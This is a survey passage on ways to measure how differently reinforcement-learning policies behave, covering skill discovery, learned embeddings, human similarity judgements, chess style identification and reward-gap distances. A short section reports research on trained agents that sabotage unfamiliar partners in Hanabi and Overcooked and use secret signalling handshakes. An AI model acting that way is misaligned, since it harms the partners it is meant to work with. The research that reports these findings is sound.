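The quantities PCA keeps depend on their units. Suppose a robot's position has a standard deviation of 1 metre and one of its joint angles has a standard deviation of 20 degrees. If PCA can keep only one number, it keeps the angle, because 20 is more than 1. Recording the position in millimetres changes its standard deviation to 1,000, so PCA keeps the position instead. Dividing each quantity by its own standard deviation removes this dependence, but it also gives a noisy sensor as much weight as the position.

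An autoencoder can also reconstruct perfectly and still give poor distances. In case B, it could encode the agents at 0, 1 and 10 metres as 0, 10 and 1. The decoder could recover all three positions, but the agents at 0 and 10 metres would have the closest codes. Networks tend to give similar recordings similar codes, but a low reconstruction error doesn't require it.

Embeddings can also separate recordings of the same gait because they start at different points in the stride. In the simplified trot of case C, each leg is either 20 degrees forward or 20 degrees back. Two recordings of this trot that start half a stride apart differ by 40 degrees in all four legs at every moment, while a trot and a pace differ in only two legs. To rebuild both recordings, the code must store where in the stride each one started. An embedding that preserves distances between recordings would place the two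 trot recordings further apart than the trot and the pace.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, object that reconstruction captures the variation among the solutions found so far, which may not be the variation that leads to better ones. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) addresses this kind of problem by steering AURORA toward behaviours that help with a later task. This requires knowing the task, so the choice of which differences matter is no longer neutral.

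### Telling policies apart

Another approach is to train a network to recognise which policy produced a recording. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, use this idea to teach a simulated robot a set of skills without any task reward. Their method, DIAYN, picks a skill z at random at the start of each run, and the agent follows it until the run ends. A classifier looks at single states and estimates the probability q(z|s) that skill z produced state s. At each step the agent earns

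log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of picking that skill. With two equally likely skills, the reward is 0 when the classifier can only guess and log 2, about 0.69, when it is certain and right. The classifier and the agent help each other, because the agent earns more by visiting states that reveal its skill.

The classifier is given states and not actions, because an outside observer can't see an action that has no effect. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that grips a cup more or less tightly without moving it. For the same reason, the two jump buttons in case A make no difference to the classifier. In their experiments, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, to do flips and to fall over. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but none of its skills made it walk straight.

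However, even a tiny difference between agents is enough for accurate classification if it is consistent. Suppose two agents each try to stand still, and their positions vary with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If they stand 6 centimetres apart, the best possible classifier is right 99.9% of the time. The average reward is then 0.69, its maximum to two decimal places. Moving one agent 10 metres away would add less than 0.01.

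Eysenbach and colleagues recognise that skills can be distinguishable without being meaningfully different, so they reward each skill for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions spread each agent's position by 1 metre instead of 1 centimetre, the agents must be 6 metres apart instead of 6 centimetres for the classifier to be equally accurate. The randomness sets the scale at which differences count, much as the bandwidth of a kernel does. They prove that on a grid, the best solution divides the cells evenly among the skills and spreads each skill evenly over its share. On a robot, how well this works depends on how far random actions move the body.

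Later work found that this is often not far enough. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) explains that objectives of this kind can reach their maximum through small differences in state, so the skills may barely move the agent. It therefore rewards the agent for the straight-line distance it covers in state space. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) argues that this reward mostly varies the position of the robot's own body, which is easy to change, and neglects the objects around it. It learns a distance that gives more weight to whatever is hard to control.

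METRA makes the change from classification to distance explicit. Park and colleagues learn a function that scores pairs of skill and state, and they compare its average on real pairs with its average on randomly matched pairs. The score can change by at most 1 for each step between two states, so skills must lead to distant states to get very different scores. A classifier without this limit can become much more confident between two nearby states.

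A researcher can also limit what the classifier sees, which again leaves the choice of features to a person. According to *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022), methods of this type often use only the robot's horizontal position. DUSDi, described in *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), rewards a skill for affecting chosen variables and penalises it for affecting others.

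### Recognising an agent from another run

DIAYN trains policies to be recognisable. Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, start from finished policies and learn an embedding from a few of their runs. They use two training signals. For identification, the network embeds two runs of one agent and one run of another, with the loss

(1 + exp(n − p))^(−2),

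where p is the distance between the two runs of the same agent and n is the distance from the first of these to the other agent's run. If the distances are equal, the loss is 0.25. If n exceeds p by 5, it is about 0.00004, so pushing the agents further apart gains almost nothing. And since the network can scale its outputs freely, a difference of one millimetre in behaviour can become a gap of 5 in the embedding.

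The second signal is imitation. A policy network receives the embedding of one run and is trained to predict the same agent's actions in another run. This favours embeddings that keep details useful for predicting actions, even details that other agents share. Both signals take actions as input, so both can separate the jumpers of case A. But the encoder averages over the steps of a run, so it loses their order.

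Grover and colleagues tested the embeddings on 25 simulated four-legged wrestlers and on listeners that follow a speaker's message to a landmark. The table gives the average distance between embeddings of the same agent, divided by the average distance between those of different agents. Lower values mean runs of the same agent cluster more tightly.

| Training signal | Known wrestlers | New wrestlers | Known listeners | New listeners |
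|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Identification | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Imitation separated the wrestlers slightly better than identification did, although only identification rewards separation directly. New listeners were hard to tell apart with any signal. Wrestlers that received their opponent's embedding as an extra input did better against unfamiliar opponents, and giving them a wrong embedding made them worse. But the ratios in the table don't test whether similar agents are closer together than dissimilar ones, since an embedding that placed all 25 wrestlers at equal distances from each other could score perfectly.

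### Human judgements of similarity

People often can't define what makes two behaviours different, but they can say which of several behaviours are most alike. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, point out that even experts struggle to write a descriptor for complex games such as StarCraft. Two methods therefore learn a descriptor from people's comparisons.

Ding and colleagues show three solutions and ask whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. If the answer is the second, the loss is

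max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the embeddings of the solutions, D is the distance between them and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the third solution is further from the first than the second is by at least the margin. In case B, a person would say that the agent at 0 metres is more like the one at 1 metre than the one at 10. With a margin of 1, the embedding 0, 1, 10 has zero loss, but so does 0, 1, 2. A single answer gives only an order, and it takes many overlapping comparisons to pin down the relative distances. The method keeps asking questions as the search proceeds, because early solutions are often poor and don't show what later ones will differ in.

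Wang and colleagues also show three solutions, but ask which two are most similar and which two are most different. If solutions 1 and 2 are the most similar pair and 1 and 3 the most different, their model gives that judgement the probability

P = exp(λ s₁₂) / (exp(λ s₁₂) + exp(λ s₁₃)),

where s₁₂ and s₁₃ are the similarities of the embeddings, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, and λ sets how sharply the model distinguishes the pairs. The loss is −log P. With λ = 5 and similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, P is 0.98. Unlike the loss with a margin, this one never reaches exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the similarities apart.

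Ding and colleagues compared their method with four versions of AURORA on a robot arm and on a robot in a maze. They divided the space of possible positions into cells and measured the percentage of cells that each method reached. The "final collection" percentage counts only the solutions a method had kept at the end.

| Source of the descriptor | Arm, whole search | Arm, final collection | Maze, whole search | Maze, final collection |
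|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (best AURORA result) | 63.2 | 20.3 | 46.7 | 23.7 |
| Similarity judgements | 77.3 | 59.9 | 51.3 | 27.2 |
| True position | 79.5 | 79.5 | 52.7 | 52.6 |

The judgements helped a great deal with the arm and less in the maze. In both tests, a program, not a person, made the judgements by comparing true positions. The scores also measure true positions, so an advantage over reconstruction isn't surprising. The experiment shows that comparisons contain enough information to recover a simple distance that is already known.

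A third task, generating varied images, used a model trained on people's judgements of image similarity. In a blind study with 50 participants, 67% of responses rated the method's images as more diverse and 25% favoured the standard method. This is better evidence that human judgements can guide a search, but the images were static, and comparing two gaits requires watching them over time.

Wang and colleagues used four simulated robots. Their target descriptor was the share of time each foot touches the ground. A program again supplied the answers, for 25,000 sets of three runs. The next table shows how often each embedding correctly picked both the most similar and the most different pair in new sets. Guessing would be right one time in six (16.7%).

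| Robot | Autoencoder | Loss of Ding and colleagues | Loss of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 17.1% | 35.6% | 56.3% |
| Two-legged walker | 24.6% | 55.8% | 65.5% |
| Four-legged robot | 36.5% | 61.2% | 71.9% |
| Humanoid | 25.1% | 31.0% | 31.2% |

For the cheetah, the autoencoder did no better than guessing. It had learned to reconstruct the runs, and foot contact apparently contributed little to that. Better accuracy didn't always improve the search. With the cheetah, a simpler version of the method was less accurate, at 34.7%, but its collection of solutions scored higher on quality and variety combined. Searching with the true descriptor scored on average about 2.5 times as high as searching with the learned one.

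Even a perfect embedding would not have distinguished the trot from the pace in case C. Each foot is on the ground for the same share of the time in both idealised gaits, so their target descriptors are identical. Human judges would see the difference, but collecting 25,000 answers at ten seconds each would take about 69 hours. The judges might also disagree about how much the gait matters. Wang and colleagues leave both the number of questions and the differences between people to future work.

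### Probabilities of recorded actions

Language models already assign probabilities to text, so agents built on them can be compared without training a new encoder. In the Agent Behavior Maps of Fujikawa and colleagues, an agent's coordinates are its log-probabilities for the actions in a shared set of recorded runs, minus the average of those log-probabilities. Subtracting the average removes the agent's overall confidence and leaves the pattern of which actions it gives relatively high or low probability in which situations.

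The squared distance between two agents' coordinates is related to the trajectory KL, which is the sum of the action KLs along the way. Let D² be the average squared difference between the centred log-probabilities at a step, and T the average number of steps in a recorded run. For two similar agents,

trajectory KL ≈ ½ × T × D².

A one-step example shows when this works. One agent chooses each of two actions half the time, and another chooses the first 60% of the time. If half of the recorded actions come from each agent, the estimate is 0.020, and so is the true KL averaged over both directions. If the second agent instead chooses the first action 99% of the time, the estimate is 2.0 but the true value is 1.1, because squaring gives too much weight to actions that one agent is very unlikely to take.

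Fujikawa and colleagues checked the estimate on ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks. Eight models solved 988 tasks, and every model scored every run, which gave measured KLs for all 28 pairs of models. The estimates put the pairs in nearly the same order as the measured values (Spearman rank correlation 0.95), but they were too high by a median factor of 7.5, and using more recorded runs didn't reduce this factor. Summing the differences over each run before squaring them gave almost the same order (correlation 0.94) but overestimated the KL by a factor of 74.

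The researchers then placed 100 models on a map, using 500 recorded runs from two of the models. They ran each model on new tasks and compared its action sequences with those of its five nearest neighbours on the map. One comparison used the edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other) divided by the length of the longer sequence. Neighbours on the map were closer than the remaining models by 0.88 standard deviations. The gap was 0.40 when neighbours were instead chosen by similar model size, 0.62 when they came from the same model family, and 0.65 when they had similar success rates.

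The figure was still 0.60 when only neighbours from other model families were allowed, so the similarity was not only due to related models behaving alike. Adjusting for success rate and size as well lowered it to 0.31. The similarity faded with distance on the map and had disappeared by about the 30th neighbour. In three other environments, neighbours on the map were still more alike than average, but overall about as alike as models with similar success rates. Each model played each task only once, so some of the measured differences may be chance variation between runs.

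The map can also show the effect of changing the software around a model. Fujikawa and colleagues tested 12 models on a customer-service benchmark, adding components such as a planning step or a search through past events. The shift from adding two components was close to the sum of their separate shifts, with a median cosine of 0.90. The match was weaker in ALFWorld, where the median was 0.63.

Since the method works with the probabilities of actions, it would separate the two jumpers in case A. It can't detect differences in situations that the recorded runs never reach. It also needs the log-probabilities a model assigns to given text, which many commercial models don't provide.

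### Chess players and playing style

Chess tests how much an embedding can learn from style, because all players have the same basic aim, to win. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a network to identify players by their moves. The network turns each game into a vector of 512 numbers, and a player's position in the embedding is the average of their games' vectors. Training moves each game's vector toward the average of the same player's other games and away from the averages of other players. The training data contained 63.7 million games by 16,181 players on the online platform Lichess.

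In the main test, the network received 100 games by an unknown player and had to identify that player among 2,844 candidates, using 100 other games from each candidate for reference. It was right 98% of the time for players it had never seen in training. Many players repeat memorised openings, so the researchers also ran the test without the first 15 moves of each game. The network was then right 86% of the time. A simple method that compared only five moves per game got 93% with the openings and 24% without them. With all 41,184 players as candidates and no openings, the network's accuracy was 54%.

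If all these players are trying to win, the network must be recognising mostly style, and a large distance between two embeddings is no evidence that the players have different objectives. The network could also be recognising skill, so McIlroy-Young and colleagues repeated the test among players whose ratings differed by less than 100 points. Accuracy was between 92% and 100%, so the network doesn't depend on differences in overall strength. However, these tests were easier because they had at most 522 candidates, and players with equal ratings can still be good at different things, such as endgames or quick attacks.

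Players may also have preferences besides winning. Someone might enjoy sacrificing pieces, want to practise a particular opening, or prefer a safe draw to a risky attempt to win. These are at least partly differences in objective, and they would help to identify a player just as a habit would. The test can't separate such preferences from habits, because it only checks whether the network identifies the right player.

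Openings remained important even after the researchers removed them from the test games. Given only later moves, the main network, whose training included openings, identified 99% of 232 players, while a network trained only on later moves identified 39%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that the main network draws on what it learned about openings. They also divided individual players' games as White into those that began by moving the king's pawn two squares and those that began with the queen's pawn. By this measure, the two sets of one player's games were on average as far apart as the games of different players.

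Accuracy was much lower for top players. With the first 15 moves removed, the network identified 31% of 408 high-ranked players among 2,157 candidates. With complete games it identified 55%, while the simple comparison of openings identified 65%. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which trains models to play like individual grandmasters, warns that its own setting has the conditions in which this kind of identification fails.

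Other methods use an embedding to reproduce a player's choices. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) fits a short style vector to each player and uses it to steer a model that plays chess. The vectors identify players about as well as earlier methods do, and the paper also applies the approach to the video game Rocket League. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that counting correctly predicted moves is not enough to judge such imitations, and compares distributions of behaviour using Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the former world champion Alexander Alekhine, the divergence was 0.175 for a general model, 0.129 for a model trained on his games, and 0.100 for one that also searched ahead. It was 0.051 for Alekhine's own held-out games, which indicates roughly how much two samples from the same player differ.

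Lin proposes a more general measure of playing style for games. A network groups similar game screens into discrete states, and the measure compares the actions that two players choose in the states both of them reach. Players are therefore not treated as different merely because their games reached different states, but the measure gives little information about players whose games hardly overlap. A later version also counts the share of states that the players have in common. By that measure, one player's king's-pawn and queen's-pawn games would again look less alike, because they share few positions. Lin tested the measure on racing games, Atari games, the puzzle game 2048 and Go, where the task was to identify 200 players.

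*Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) defines a player's style most broadly, as the entire probability distribution over the games they play. It summarises each game by a signature, a series of features that preserve the order of events, and averages the signatures over many games. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, two different distributions always have different average signatures, so a measure that uses the full series detects every difference in style. But differences in skill or in what players want also change the distribution of games, so this definition counts them as differences in style too.

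## How the measure decides which differences count

Total variation, Wasserstein distance, MMD and the distance between expected features can all be used to compare the visits of two policies. Each then equals, up to a constant factor, the largest difference in the policies' returns under any reward from a certain set. The measures differ in which rewards that set contains.

### Distances as gaps in return

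When reward depends only on the state, a policy's return is its average reward over its visits, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with visitation distributions d and d′ therefore have returns that differ by

J(π) − J(π′) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ (d(s) − d′(s)) r(s).

Keep the policies fixed and let r range over a set of rewards R. The largest gap is then

max |J(π) − J(π′)| = 1/(1 − γ) × max |E[r(x)] − E[r(y)]|,

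where x comes from the first policy's visits and y from the second's. Statisticians call the maximum on the right an integral probability metric. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, use such metrics to study whether a recommender system serves two groups of users equally well in the long run.

Suppose R contains every reward between 0 and 1. The gap is largest if the reward is 1 in each state that the first policy visits more often than the second, and 0 elsewhere. It then adds up the first policy's excess visits in those states. Both distributions sum to 1, so the excess equals the shortfall in the other states, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is total variation. In the corridor with γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 in the right cell alone gives "always right" a return of 1 and "always left" a return of 0. The gap of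 1 is the total variation, 0.5, divided by 1 − γ. (Rewards between −1 and 1 would double it.)

If the reward can instead take any size but change by at most 1 per metre, the maximum is the dual form of the Wasserstein distance, with the reward as the scoring function. Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?*, use this distance to study training. They add up the distances between successive policies and divide the total by the direct distance from the first policy to the last. A ratio of 1 means training took the shortest route, and a higher ratio means it took a longer one.

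For expected features, the rewards are weighted sums r(s) = w · φ(s), where the weight vector w has norm at most 1. The gap per step is w · (ψ − ψ′). Its maximum is ‖ψ − ψ′‖, reached when w points in the same direction as ψ − ψ′. Apart from its scale, the reward that achieves this maximum is the bonus φ · (ψ − ψ′) that Zahavy and colleagues use in DOMiNO. Each policy in DOMiNO trains on the linear reward that most favours it over its nearest neighbour.

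The same argument gives MMD when the kernel replaces the features. The allowed rewards are weighted sums of kernel functions centred at points cᵢ, r(s) = Σ wᵢ k(s, cᵢ), with the limit Σ wᵢ wⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ) ≤ 1. The largest gap in expected reward between the two policies is the MMD, not its square.

In case B, three agents stand still at 0, 1 and 10 metres. The table gives the largest gap per step for each pair. With γ = 0.99, the gaps in return are 100 times as large.

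| Rewards in the set | Resulting distance | 0 and 1 m | 0 and 10 m | 1 and 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything between 0 and 1 | Total variation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At most 1 of change per metre | Wasserstein | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Bumps about a metre wide | Gaussian MMD, σ = 1 m | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Proportional to position, at most 1 per metre | Expected position | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Only 1 for standing on the charging pad | Gap in charging | 1 | 1 | 0 |

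Total variation puts all three agents equally far apart because its set of reward functions includes one that gives 1 for standing at exactly 0 metres and nothing for standing even slightly away. Most tasks don't call for such a reward, but it would be about right for a robot that has to hold a plug in a socket.

### Choosing a measure means choosing rewards

Choosing one of these distances therefore means choosing a set of rewards whose returns matter. If the set contains only the task's own reward, all policies that are best at the task are at distance zero from each other. If it contains every bounded reward, two agents a millimetre apart can count as being as different as two agents in different cities.

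A narrow set of rewards can hide differences completely. In case C, a reward that adds up separate amounts for each joint gives an idealised trot and pace the same return. A reward of 1 whenever both left legs are forward would distinguish them, because this happens half the time in the pace and never in the trot.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) chooses between the same sets, but to limit how much errors in a learned model of the environment can distort the return of policies trained on it. It prefers total variation to the Wasserstein distance because bounded rewards are common, whereas the smoothness that the Wasserstein version requires is generally impossible to verify in its setting. This choice is sensible when an overestimate is safe, but a measure that is at its maximum for nearly every pair is of little use for ranking policies.

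A researcher can also list the rewards explicitly. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, have a language model write reward functions as short programs and train one policy on each. They then score every policy under every reward in the population, rescale the scores for each reward to run from 0 to 1, and compare two policies by the cosine distance between their lists of scores. A reader can see which differences count by reading the programs.

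But the rescaling and the cosine also affect the result. Two policies with scores of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25) are at distance zero, because the cosine does not depend on the overall size of the scores. Adding a third policy to the population can also change the distance between the first two. If the only two policies earn 10 and 12 under some reward, their rescaled scores are 0 and 1. If a third policy earns 110, those scores become 0 and 0.02, so the first two look almost the same on that reward.

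The reward that best separates two policies may not be one that either policy optimises, so finding it does not identify either agent's objective.

### Measures that are not gaps in return

Rewards can also depend on actions. The formula still works if visits to state-action pairs replace visits to states, so Nkhumise and colleagues define the ground distance as the distance between two states plus the distance between two actions. In case A, suppose the reward is 1 for pressing the first jump button and −1 for pressing the second. If the character jumps in a fifth of its steps, the two jumpers' rewards differ by 0.4 per step, although they visit the same states equally often. Chi and colleagues prove that, for any two policies with the same reward, the gap per step is at most the largest possible reward times the average difference in action probabilities, plus the distance between their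 visits to states. For the jumpers, the first part is 0.4 and the second is 0, so the bound equals the actual gap.

Distances between action choices at fixed reference states can count differences in states that neither policy reaches. Two corridor policies that differ only in a cell they never enter have the same return under every reward, yet they are a third apart if all cells count equally. However, total variation between action choices does limit the gap in immediate reward. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) uses the fact that, with rewards between 0 and 1, two policies' expected immediate rewards in a state differ by at most this amount. The average over reference states is therefore the largest possible gap in expected immediate reward when both agents are placed in those states and stopped after one action.

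Even when applied to visits, KL and Jensen–Shannon can't be written as the largest gap over any set of rewards, because any such gap obeys the triangle inequality and they violate it.

Most learned embeddings have no such interpretation either. An exception is an embedding that averages a network's output over the states an agent visits, since that output can serve as φ. The rewards are then weighted sums of the network's outputs, which may mean nothing to a person. Wasserstein distances between whole runs fit the formula if the reward is a score for a complete run, such as the number of clockwise laps a guard walks.

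### What each measure ignores

We can also see what a measure counts by listing the changes that don't affect it. Renaming the states shuffles which position belongs to which state, in the same way for both policies. Rescaling changes the unit of one coordinate for both. The last two columns of the table compare a policy with an altered version of itself that either visits the same states in another order or uses different actions with the same effects. Visits are long-run shares of time, and features are positions.

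| Measure | Rename states | Rescale a coordinate | Reorder time | Swap equivalent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation between actions | No effect | No effect | Counts | Counts |
| Total variation between visits | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Gaussian MMD between visits | Counts | Counts | No effect | No effect |
| Wasserstein distance between visits | Counts | Counts | No effect | No effect |
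| Distance between expected features | Counts | Counts | No effect | No effect |
| Step-by-step distance between runs | Counts | Counts | Counts | No effect |

None of the four changes affects total variation between visits. This makes it independent of units, but it is also why it fails in case B. If we swap the names "1 metre" and "10 metres", the pair at 0 and 1 becomes the pair at 0 and 10. A measure that ignores names must give both pairs the same distance. The other measures of visits use the positions, so their results depend on how we describe those positions.

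For example, three robots stand still. Robot A is upright at 0 metres, robot B is upright at 3 metres, and robot C is at 0 metres but leans forward by 10 degrees. Each robot's state is a pair of numbers, its position and its lean, and the ground distance is the straight-line distance between two such pairs.

| Units | A to B | A to C | Nearer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres and degrees | 3 | 10 | B |
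| Metres and radians | 3 | 0.17 | C |
| Centimetres and degrees | 300 | 10 | C |

The robots do the same thing in every row. The distances shown are both the Wasserstein distances and the distances between expected features. A Gaussian MMD with a fixed bandwidth would give the same order wherever it hasn't levelled off. The first row's set of rewards includes one that rises by 1 per degree, so C's lean can be worth 10. In the second row, a reward can rise by at most 1 per radian, so the same lean is worth at most 0.17.

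Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the units but makes the result depend on which robots supply the data. With standard deviations of 1 metre and 5 degrees, B is 3 away from A and C is 2 away. If the data also include robots that roam across a field, the standard deviation of position might be 30 metres, which would put B only 0.1 away and reverse the order again, even though A, B and C are unchanged.

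### Which yardstick shows that a method is more diverse

Papers that propose a way to find varied policies need a second measure to show that the results are varied. Fu and colleagues used three such measures. For a simulated humanoid, they measured the distance between joint torques, the turning forces at the joints. For StarCraft battles, they estimated the entropy of all the states a set of policies visits. For football, they counted passing routes.

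By the torque measure, SIPO with the Wasserstein distance scored 0.71, and the cross-entropy method of Zhou and colleagues scored 0.53. Fu and colleagues left torques out of the input to the diversity measures to keep the comparison fair. They also implemented DOMiNO, which scored only 0.01. Their implementation could be at fault, but DOMiNO was spreading out averages of the robot's state, and policies with different average states can use the same torques. The low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that DOMiNO's policies were similar by its own measure.

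State entropy measures how widely the pooled states of a set of policies spread. Fu and colleagues estimate it from the distance between each state and its 12th-nearest neighbour. They chose it for StarCraft because different winning strategies tend to use different parts of the map. However, it doesn't compare policies with each other. Four copies of one agent that divides its time equally among eight rooms have an entropy of log 8, or 2.08. Four agents that each stay in a different room have only log 4, or 1.39, even though the second set contains different policies and the first doesn't.

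Fu and colleagues ran into this kind of error in football, where they also used state entropy at first. The scores didn't match what they saw in the replays. In one comparison on the counter-attack scenario, four policies from training runs that differed only in their seeds all kept passing to the same player. They scored 0.0397, higher than the 0.0378 for four SIPO policies with distinct passing strategies. A pass between players who stand close together hardly changes the state, while a shot from a different position changes it a lot.

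They therefore wrote a rule for passing routes. It lists the attacker nearest to the ball at each moment of a winning run, drops moments when the ball is in transit, and removes repeats. Two policies count as the same if their lists are identical. The table gives averages for sets of four policies over training runs in the counter-attack scenario.

| Training method | State entropy | Distinct routes |
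|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 0.039 | 1.7 |
| SIPO, kernel version | 0.037 | 3.3 |
| MMD method of Masood and Doshi-Velez | 0.036 | 2.3 |
| Cross-entropy method of Zhou and colleagues | 0.034 | 2.0 |
| SIPO, Wasserstein version | 0.031 | 3.0 |

Ordinary training with different seeds ranks first by entropy and last by routes. The Wasserstein version of SIPO ranks last by entropy and second by routes. Fu and colleagues have a good reason to prefer routes, since anyone can watch the replays. But they adopted the route-based rule after seeing the entropy scores, and it ignores where players run and how fast they attack. It could also count a single policy that varies its passes as different from itself.

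A claim that one pair of policies is "more diverse" than another is incomplete unless it names the measure. Suppose two agents stay 1 centimetre apart. Their total variation distance is 1, and their Wasserstein distance is 0.01 metres. In a second pair, one agent stays at 0 while the other spends half its time at 0 and half at 10 metres, which gives a total variation distance of 0.5 and a Wasserstein distance of 5 metres. A method that maximises total variation would choose the first pair and do badly if graded by Wasserstein distance, even with no mistake in the method or the grading. Grading a method by the measure it maximises shows whether the optimiser worked, while grading it by another measure also tests whether the two measures agree on the policies it found.

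In Habitats, Bolouri and colleagues report that their final populations are 1.8 times as diverse as those of a simpler version without a planning step to guide the search. But they measure each population's diversity under its own evolved rewards, so part of the difference could come from the rewards and not from the policies. Hussing and colleagues likewise let each training method supply its own reference states, so a method whose policies reach only easy states could look more consistent for that reason.

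### Judging policies by whether they can work together

Another option is to ask whether a difference has practical consequences. In a cooperative task, one can exchange partners and see if the score falls. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, use this to train varied teams. A team's self-play return is its score with its usual members, and the cross-play return of two teams is the score when a member of one works with a member of the other. Two teams are compatible if cross-play does at least as well as self-play. Their method, LIPO, trains each team A in a population to maximise

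self-play return of A − λ × (highest cross-play return of A with any other team),

where λ sets how strongly the method pushes teams apart.

For example, suppose two robots earn a reward of 1 if they stop within 2 metres of each other. One team always stops at 0 metres, another at 1 metre and a third at 10. Members of the first two teams can swap partners without losing reward, but neither team can work with the third. This matches the usual judgement in case B, and the scale comes from the task instead of a bandwidth. The measure also ignores differences between equivalent actions. If two characters have to jump together, it doesn't matter which of two jump buttons a new partner presses.

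In a version of the cooking game Overcooked with several recipes, one run of LIPO produced eight teams, some of which preferred the same dish. Two teams preferred tomato and carrot salad, and two others preferred chopped lettuce. Of the remaining four, one preferred chopped onion and another preferred tomato and lettuce salad.

Charakorn and colleagues prove that incompatible policies are not similar, but dissimilar policies can still work together perfectly. In a task where two agents had to meet at one of four landmarks, their method, LIPO, found all four. To get varied paths to the same landmark, they added a second term that rewards a policy when a classifier can recognise a randomly chosen label from its behaviour.

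Compatibility also isn't a distance in the mathematical sense. A team that stops at 2.5 metres would be compatible with the team at 1 metre, which is compatible with the team at 0, but the teams at 0 and 2.5 metres would not be compatible. This violates the triangle inequality, so Fu and colleagues' proof that sequential training can match joint training at half the minimum distance doesn't apply to compatibility.

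A more serious problem is that agents can deliberately lower the cross-play score. Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that LIPO gives agents an incentive to act against partners that behave differently. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) found that agents trained this way learned to recognise unfamiliar partners and then play unplayable cards. A low score can also mean only that an agent fails at the slightest deviation from what it is used to.

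Cui and colleagues' remedy makes it hard for an agent to know whom it is playing with. At every step of training, the program randomly picks either an earlier agent or a copy of the new agent as the new agent's partner. The reward counts negatively with the earlier agent and as usual with the copy. The program also redraws the hidden cards at every step, so that earlier moves can't serve as a secret signal. If the partner is the earlier agent, the program draws them as if that agent had made all the moves so far. If the partner is a copy, the program draws them as if the policy from the previous round of training had made the moves. In the first round, that policy plays at random.

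*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* also aims to prevent such signals, which it calls handshakes. But according to *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), its agents still sabotage unfamiliar partners in Overcooked by blocking the plate dispenser so that nobody can finish a dish. The 2025 paper's method lowers cross-play only where necessary to improve self-play. On a small kitchen layout, agents from different teams trained with this method worked well together. The paper concludes that this layout allows very little genuine variety, so the low cross-play scores of earlier methods there had measured sabotage.

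Teammates can also be compared by which partner works best with them. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) trains a best partner for each teammate and records how well every partner does with every teammate. If the same partner is best for two teammates, there is no need to tell them apart, even if they move differently. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) instead measures the share of states in which two teammates choose different actions. By this measure, its 80 trained teammates differ strongly from four families of hand-written ones, which the paper takes as evidence that working with the hand-written families requires real adaptation. But two cooks who take different routes to the oven could differ just as much by this measure, even if the same partner is best for both.

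For agents that work alone, new tasks can test variety in the way new partners do for agents that work together. Bolouri and colleagues chose ten card-handling tasks before their search began. They then froze 15 of each method's policies and trained another policy to switch among them. After 10,000 practice runs, the Habitats set won more paired comparisons than the sets from two simpler methods, and it also beat policies trained from scratch for 20,000 runs. This is better evidence of useful variety than the diversity scores, because all the methods faced the same tasks. However, a different ten tasks might favour a different set of policies.

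## From a distance to a verdict: thresholds, sampling error and seeds

Deciding whether two policies 0.3 apart count as different requires a rule that turns distances into verdicts. The simplest rule is to set a threshold δ and count policies as distinct if they are at least δ apart. A statistical test checks whether a measured distance is larger than chance alone would produce. Clustering sorts a collection of policies into groups. Each rule can give different verdicts from the same distances, depending on its settings.

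### Thresholds have no natural unit

SIPO, the method of Fu and colleagues, requires every new policy to stay at least δ away from the earlier ones. They chose a separate δ for each task:

| Task | Wasserstein version | Kernel version |
|---|---|---|
| Football, three attackers against one defender | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Football, corner kick | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Football, counter-attack | 0.012 | 0.015 |
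| StarCraft, two units against one | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| StarCraft, two units against 64 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

The largest Wasserstein threshold is 50 times the smallest, but this doesn't mean that policies in that StarCraft battle had to differ 50 times as much. The states of the two games consist of different quantities, and the scale of SIPO's scoring network is arbitrary. The kernel thresholds run roughly the opposite way, so the table can't show which task had the strictest requirement. (The kernel bonus as the paper defines it is never positive, so those thresholds presumably use a shifted or reversed scale.)

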